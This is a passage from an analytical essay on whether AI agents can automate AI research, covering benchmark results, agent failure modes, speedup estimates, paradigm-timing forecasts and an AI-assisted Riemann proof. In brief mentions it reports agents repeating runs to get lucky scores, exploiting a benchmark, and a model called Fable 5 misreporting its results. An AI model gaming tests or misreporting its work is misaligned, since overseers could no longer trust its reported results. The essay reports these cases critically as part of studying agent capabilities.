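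The agent beat the older methods in 1 of 15 attempts and completed 26.5% of the 39 sub-tasks. Its one success was on explaining a model's predictions for time series, where it invented a method that did better overall than the published one. The new method scored 0.589 on one of the two measures, compared with 0.463 for the published method. On the other it scored 0.525, which was below even the older method's 0.573. So agents of that generation could occasionally make a real discovery, but not reliably.

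The experiment also helps separate having ideas from carrying them out, because in some runs the researchers told the agent the published paper's main idea without giving it any code. On a problem about splitting scientific text into tokens, the agent reached 83% of the published score with this hint, compared with 49% in its best attempt without it. The hint made no real difference on a continual-learning problem. On a reinforcement-learning problem, the agent understood the idea, but the component that should have generated practice data never produced any. The agent's average return was 71, compared with 4,102 for the published method.

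Some of the mistakes were basic. One agent checked an unchanged log file at least six times over eight hours and decided that the computer was delaying the output, when the training run had actually crashed. Another cancelled three working jobs after 52 minutes because their logs were empty. Extra time and money made little difference, and scores usually stopped rising after about nine hours.

A better-known success came from the AI Scientist, a system built by the company Sakana AI to generate ideas, run experiments and write papers. In 2025 its second version produced three papers, which the team submitted to a workshop at the ICLR conference for blind review. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand.

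Workshops have lower standards than main conferences, and reviewers often disagree. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, and the second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted. If each of three weak papers had a one-in-three chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one would be accepted is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. The AI Scientist did poorly when Garikaparthi and colleagues tested it on their own problems, where a program measured the results.

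### Why did the agents fail?

The hint experiment and InnovationEval both suggest that weak execution was a bigger obstacle than a lack of ideas. Models with knowledge of SDPO still couldn't get its full benefit. With the two unpublished papers, by contrast, the agents ran their experiments competently but chose poor ones. The much larger budget may explain part of this difference. So may the newer model, since companies had spent the months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.8 improving their agents' engineering.

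Several of these failures could come from the missing abilities that sceptics describe, but each also has a more ordinary explanation.

| What went wrong | Missing ability that might explain it | More ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped exploring after 5 of 42 planned hours (Kirgis and colleagues) | World model: no good sense of what a small test can settle | Habits from training on shorter tasks |
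| Forgot page limits and instructions (Kirgis and colleagues) | Continual learning | Poor summaries when the context window filled up |
| Watched a dead training run for hours (Garikaparthi and colleagues) | World model: wrong expectations about a working run | Careless checking |
| Proposed the same kind of method in over 20 runs (Garikaparthi and colleagues) | Continual learning: no run built on the last | The starting code pointed every run the same way |
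| Fell short of SDPO with the paper available (Owen and Bye) | Sample efficiency: one description was not enough | Coding errors or bad settings |
| Repeated runs to get a lucky score (Owen and Bye) | None | Training that rewarded high scores |

Poor sample efficiency is the explanation with the least support. An agent that needed many more trials than a person would run out of budget while still learning from each one. Opus 4.8 left most of its budget unspent and usually erred by concluding too much from too few trials. GPT-5.6 Sol did run out, but because it spread its budget over many hypotheses.

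The case for continual learning is harder to judge. Agents lost track of instructions during long projects, and GPT-5's scores levelled off within a day, but better notes might fix both problems without any change to the weights. More importantly, none of these tests followed an agent through a series of related projects. A human researcher who wrote a bad first paper would learn from the reviews and probably write a better second one. To test whether an agent can do this, researchers would have to give it several questions in the same field and let it keep its notes or update its weights between them.

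Of the three, poor world models are the most plausible explanation for the agents' failures, because their predictions were often badly wrong. One agent on the reinforcement-learning problem wrote that its returns "should improve substantially" when they were close to zero. Kirgis and colleagues think their agents had no realistic idea of how much they could do in an hour, perhaps because they learned about research from text written by people, who work much more slowly. But an agent with good predictions could still fail if it ignored results that contradicted them. In several cases the agents saw bad results and explained them away, which looks more like poor judgment than ignorance.

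The AI reviewers make this diagnosis even harder. They found the worst faults in the agents' papers, so the models had some ability to judge research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use such reviews as rewards in reinforcement learning. If this worked, agents might acquire better judgment through current training methods. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. Mixing agents' papers with strong human ones would test whether the reviewers can tell them apart.

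The case-study coauthors also disagree about the cause. Some see a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into an early belief or looked only one step ahead. The logs show what an agent did and wrote, and all of these explanations fit them. Misreporting is the exception, because Fable 5 stated its reason. A better learner would not necessarily be more honest, so a new paradigm might not fix misreporting.

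### What each side would have predicted

Sutskever and Patel would have expected much of what happened in the tests of whole projects. An agent that can repair a GPU cluster but can't tell a weak experiment from a strong one is much like Sutskever's student with 10,000 hours of practice.

The acceleration at Anthropic is harder for Patel to explain, because he had complained that models were becoming useful only as slowly as sceptics predicted. It also surprised less sceptical people. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration. Believers in scaling can say that all this happened with fixed weights and familiar training methods. But their view also suggests that the skills should carry over to open-ended projects, and so far that has happened much less.

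Forecasts about engineering were also too pessimistic. Before the case studies began, Kirgis and colleagues asked their collaborators to predict the results. Nine of the eleven who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents got past nearly all of them. The median forecast was a 30% chance that an agent would write a paper that deserved at least a weak acceptance.

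Scores rose quickly in the year before then and have kept rising quickly since. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models earned 65% of the available marks on Epoch AI's regular work, though an earlier attempt to automate one researcher's tasks there had failed at all of them. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its general index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, so at 14 points a year the record would have reached about 169 by November 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174.

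Research tests have not yet shown a comparable jump. In November, five models all fell short of the target on 25 open machine-learning problems, with 12 hours each on powerful GPUs, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better on InnovationEval than models from a year ago would have, and they plan to repeat the test. Kirgis and colleagues also plan further tests with newer models. Progress will be difficult to track, because each new generation of models may have been trained on the paper that the last one had to rediscover. Epoch AI will have to keep choosing new papers, and scores could then rise because the models are better at research or because the new discoveries are easier to make.

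## If a new idea is needed, could AI help to find it?

Even if the sceptics are right that AI research can't run without people until someone finds a new way for machines to learn, that discovery could be close. Improving how agents learn is itself AI research, and agents already do much of the work. They can write the code for a new training method, try it on small models and compare the results. A system that learns poorly might therefore help to build one that learns well. This bootstrapping argument challenges the sceptics' fourth premise, that AI cannot find what is missing.

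One critic who shares Patel's doubts calls the idea a "skyhook", since an AI without general intelligence would have to invent general intelligence. The objection is strong if agents must make the discovery alone, because they would have to recognise a good learning method, and they have so far been poor judges of their own experiments. But a process can produce an ability that it doesn't have. Evolution produced people who can do mathematics, though only after an enormous number of trials. And if people supply the judgment while agents do the rest, the plan isn't circular, and its value depends on how much time the agents save.

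### How much sooner would the idea arrive?

Amdahl's law gives a first estimate of the speedup. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the whole project goes 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10), or about 3.6, times faster. A discovery ten years away at the old pace would take about 2.8 years, because eight years of work shrink to 0.8 and the other two stay the same.

The calculation depends on the guess that AI can speed up 80% of the work. A team can often test a promising idea within weeks, but it may wait years for somebody to think of one. If thinking of the idea takes 80% of the time and AI speeds up only the other 20%, the discovery still takes about eight years.

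Compute for experiments is another limit. Greenblatt has suggested that the pace of AI progress grows roughly as (speed of researchers)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45. By that formula, researchers who work 3.6 times faster with the same compute make progress only twice as fast.

| What AI speeds up | Overall speed-up | Ten years become |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the work tenfold, and the rest twofold | 5.6 | 1.8 years |
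| 80% of the work tenfold | 3.6 | 2.8 years |
| 80% of the work tenfold, with compute as a limit | 2.0 | 5.0 years |
| 20% of the work tenfold | 1.2 | 8.2 years |

Compute might matter less here than in ordinary AI research if Sutskever is right that a small experiment can show that an idea works. It would matter again once a company wanted to test the idea in a large model.

### What eight times as much code is worth

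Kwa's analysis of the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic shows how a very large gain in one activity becomes a modest gain overall. In Kwa's simplest model, a researcher's output is

(code)^α × (everything else)^(1−α)

where α is the share of time that researchers spent coding before agents arrived. Kwa puts α at about a half and assumes that agents don't help with anything else. Eight times as much code then makes a researcher 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. With Greenblatt's exponent for labour, AI progress as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1.8.

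The estimate of 2.8 changes little whether extra code is a good or a poor substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, agents must have made coding more than 20 times faster to explain the eightfold increase, and researchers now spend the time they save on other work. If it is a good substitute, agents have made coding only about four times faster, and researchers now spend nearly all their time on it.

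The value of the new code matters more. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers wrote about 1.8 times as much code per finished change when they could use AI, though the true figure could be from 1.2 to 2.6. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as necessary and that about half of it might have very little value.

| Assumption about the code | Useful code | Researcher's output | Overall progress |
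|---|---|---|---|
| All of it counts | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| It is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Rush's guesses | 2.7 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

Kwa's own central estimate is that a researcher becomes about 2.5 times as productive. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which is higher than any figure in the last column. This may be because the models had improved by then or because they also helped with work other than coding.

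A new principle of learning probably requires less coding and more thought than the average project. With α = 0.2, eight times as much code makes a researcher only 1.5 times as productive. Anthropic said in April that AI had sped up engineering more than research judgment. Similarly, a software developer who replied to Kwa said that agents let their company test product ideas much faster, but that the company came up with good ones about as often as before.

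### How long do new paradigms take?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that AGI need not be far away even if language models never become AGI. He expects AGI to use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning. Even LeCun thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning, though not from language models. The missing advance might then be about as big as the transformer (2017), or at most as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

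To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *t* years will probably last about *t* more. The version he uses gives the chance of a replacement within the next *x* years as

*x* / (*t* + *x*)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of an equally important advance was 50% within nine years and 25% within three. For an advance as important as deep learning, the chance was 50% within 16 years and 25% within about five. Alexander points out that someone who insists that a new paradigm is needed should therefore give it a 25% chance of arriving in three to five years, about when believers in language models expect AGI. He thinks the wait will be shorter, because the field has far more researchers than it used to and AI will soon be helping them.

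Readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that the rule's answer depends on when it is applied. In 2018, a year after the transformer, it would have predicted the next big advance in 2019. One reader preferred to count the years between advances. Alexander's list has a gap of 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron of 1967 and modern deep learning, which suggests a wait of 40 or 50 years for something as important. Alexander replied that recent gaps should count for more because the pace of the field may have changed.

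The choice of milestone matters more than this dispute suggests. Transformers and earlier deep learning models both learn by backpropagation, which traces a network's errors back to its weights. A reader dated the breakthrough in backpropagation to 1986, and someone who thinks AGI needs an equally deep change in how machines learn should count from that year. The same formula then gives an even chance of such a change within 40 years and a 25% chance within about 13. Alexander's dates therefore fit a paradigm in the loose sense better than a new principle of learning.

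Alexander also argues, independently of Lindy's law, that laboratories have little reason to risk money on new paradigms while scaling works. If scaling stopped working, he expects "a few months of confusion" in which they would try existing proposals until one succeeded. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but most of that time went into building larger models and the computers to train them. A new method could use today's data centres immediately, so he expects progress to resume at about the old rate from wherever language models had stopped.

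Several readers thought this was too easy. One predicted that if scaling stalled, investors would pull out and spending would fall by orders of magnitude. Another replied that scaling had seemed to stall in 2024 without causing a crash, and that customers would still want the existing models. A third expected a delay of six to twelve months, partly hidden because companies could keep improving their old base models.

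The most interesting reply was that small companies can't afford to scale, so they already have a strong reason to try the alternatives. If a good one were easy to find, someone would probably have found it by now. SSI and Oak Lab are looking, and neither has published a result that would make a large company switch. However, a small company may be unable to show that its idea works at scale, so a large company whose progress had stalled could still find something useful among the ideas it had ignored. The new method might not suit its data centres, though. For example, it isn't clear that an agent that learns from one continuous stream of experience, like the one Oak Lab plans, could make use of 100,000 chips.

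### New ideas in the proofs of 2026

Until recently, a sceptic could say that language models had never produced an important new idea. In *AI daydreaming*, Gwern suggested this was because the models couldn't learn from experience and had nothing like the idle thought in which people make unexpected connections. He proposed a program to repeatedly pick pairs of concepts, ask one model to look for a link between them, and ask another to discard the bad suggestions.

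Since then, AI has helped to solve the most famous open problem in mathematics, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates suggests that this may be mathematics' "Move 37", a reference to the move by AlphaGo that astonished Go experts in its 2016 match.

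Terence Tao said in March that mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Levent Alpöge's account of the proof sounds more like a new connection (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge planned to combine two very different ideas that already worked together in a simplified problem, and he found the right setting to try this on the real one. He says Claude "far outpaced" him from there.

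His main example involves an older argument by Stepanov, which proves a version of the hypothesis for a setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. A polynomial can equal zero more than once at the same point, as x² does at 0, and Stepanov's argument depends on counting these repeats. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Alpöge and Claude tried to imitate one with a chain of theta lifts, a known operation from a different part of number theory. Claude suggested that for a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain should have √X links, which means a thousand lifts in a row for numbers up to a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

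Nobody else can yet say how new the ideas are. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, experts said that Alpöge's outline made no sense to them, and one said that only the Lean proof gave a reason to take it seriously. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". A written version would run to about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), and Alpöge thinks most of it will prove unnecessary. The Clay Institute is withholding its $1 million prize until mathematicians understand the proof, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026).

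The proof challenges Byrnes's view that a closed system of language models can't come up with useful new concepts and get them into its own weights. It doesn't refute that view, because Alpöge was part of the system and chose the direction. According to Quanta Magazine, his expertise was necessary, unlike that of the people behind other recent AI results. But even those results relied on human concepts. When OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May, the mathematician Tim Gowers noted that it had used some highly non-trivial mathematics that people had developed.

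In *AI can obviously create new knowledge*, Masley thinks language models can create a great deal of knowledge by combining existing concepts, but he finds it hard to imagine one inventing negative numbers if nothing in its training data hinted at them. The Riemann proof combines Stepanov's method, theta lifts and Fourier analysis, all of which mathematicians already had, so as far as anyone can tell it is an example of combining existing concepts.

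Combining existing ideas can achieve a surprising amount, though. Alpöge's timeline runs from an AI-generated result that OpenAI announced on 6 October to his proof on 16 November, so the work built on a result only weeks old. Claude probably hadn't seen that result in training, in which case it used new mathematics from its context window, at least with an expert's help.

A new way of learning might also combine existing ideas. The transformer did this by building a whole network around attention, which translation systems already used. Many of the methods that now let models update their weights combine familiar parts too. If the missing idea is of this kind, language models could plausibly find it. If it is more like the invention of negative numbers, Byrnes and Masley would both expect them to struggle. Byrnes's argument about how models learn doesn't settle which kind it is. Language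 models already write training code every day, and in a reply under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes says that in a system that kept training its own weights, the learning would come from the training code and not from imitation. He says such systems were outside the scope of his argument.

### Why a learning method is harder to check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", and that this includes making better AI. The first claim is plausible, because a proof checker can reject a million wrong attempts without a person checking them. Gwern's program would work well with such a critic.

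Nobody can specify in advance what a better way of learning must do as precisely as mathematicians can state the Riemann hypothesis. Researchers can score a learning method on a benchmark such as Continual Learning Bench, but an agent may raise the score by luck or by exploiting the test, as the agents in InnovationEval did. Unlike a valid proof, which stays valid, a training method that outperforms others in a small model may also do worse than them in a large one.

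Suppose agents propose 1,000 learning methods, of which one really works, and test each on a small model for $20, or $20,000 in total. If these tests wrongly pass 5% of the bad methods, about 50 go on to a larger test at $100,000 each, which adds about $5 million. If the larger test also wrongly passes 5%, and its errors are independent of the first test's, two or three bad methods remain beside the good one. An AI company could then try the remaining methods at full scale within a year, in consecutive three-month runs, and could easily afford the whole search.

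If only one proposal in 100,000 works, the same process would still send about 250 bad methods to full-scale runs, and those runs would take more than 60 years. The agents would then need better proposals or better tests, both of which require the kind of judgment the agents have lacked in open-ended research. Whether brute force can replace that judgment depends largely on how rare good learning methods are, which nobody knows.

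Unlike a proof, a learning method can be useful before anyone understands it. Companies wouldn't refuse a working training method just because its explanation was 60,000 pages long. But understanding a method helps researchers develop it further. Researchers kept Muon's advantage in larger models by working out how its settings should change with model size. Tao similarly wants mathematicians to spend less effort on being first to a proof and more on explaining it, so that a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof", according to McBurnett. If agents produced new methods faster than people could understand them, people would become worse at supplying the judgment the agents depended on.

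### Forecasting a rare discovery

Trends are a good guide when progress comes from many small improvements. If a field averages 100 independent improvements a year, the number in a given year will usually be between 90 and 110, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out. If a field instead depends on big discoveries that average one a year, there is a 37% chance of none next year and a 26% chance of two or more. Even if both fields advance equally fast on average, last year's pace is a much less reliable guide to next year's in the second field.

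A trend can also continue smoothly while something essential is missing. If current methods can master nine-tenths of a researcher's work, measures of that part will keep improving until the methods have learned almost all of it, but those measures won't show whether anyone is close to automating the rest. Alexander would reply that past discoveries have kept the overall trend going, so extrapolating it already allows for new ones. That argument is somewhat convincing for forecasts over decades. But scores on Epoch AI's general index have risen much faster since 2024, the year reasoning models appeared, and extending the earlier trend would have given forecasts that were too low.

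It is better to treat the discovery as a random event. Suppose it would take ten years on average at the old pace, with the same chance of happening each month until it does. The chance of finding it within three years is then 26%. If AI makes the search 3.6 times faster, the chance rises to 66%, while a speed-up of 1.2 times raises it only to about 30%. Most of the disagreement about dates could therefore come from disagreement about how much of the search AI can do, which the trend in the software tasks AI can complete doesn't measure.

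Forecasts of the Riemann proof show how badly people can predict a single discovery. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Williams, and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) gave a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2026. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date was in the 2040s in July and 2035 a week before the announcement. Forecasters then seem to have overcorrected. Mowshowitz reports that the odds on a betting market of someone settling P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week. He thinks 5% was too low but the jump was an overreaction.

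AI did better than expected on the Riemann hypothesis, but people remember that case because the problem was solved. There was also a way to check a solution, which a new learning method lacks. More relevant evidence would be a learning method that AI agents proposed and tested largely by themselves, and that rival companies then adopted because it worked in their own large models.
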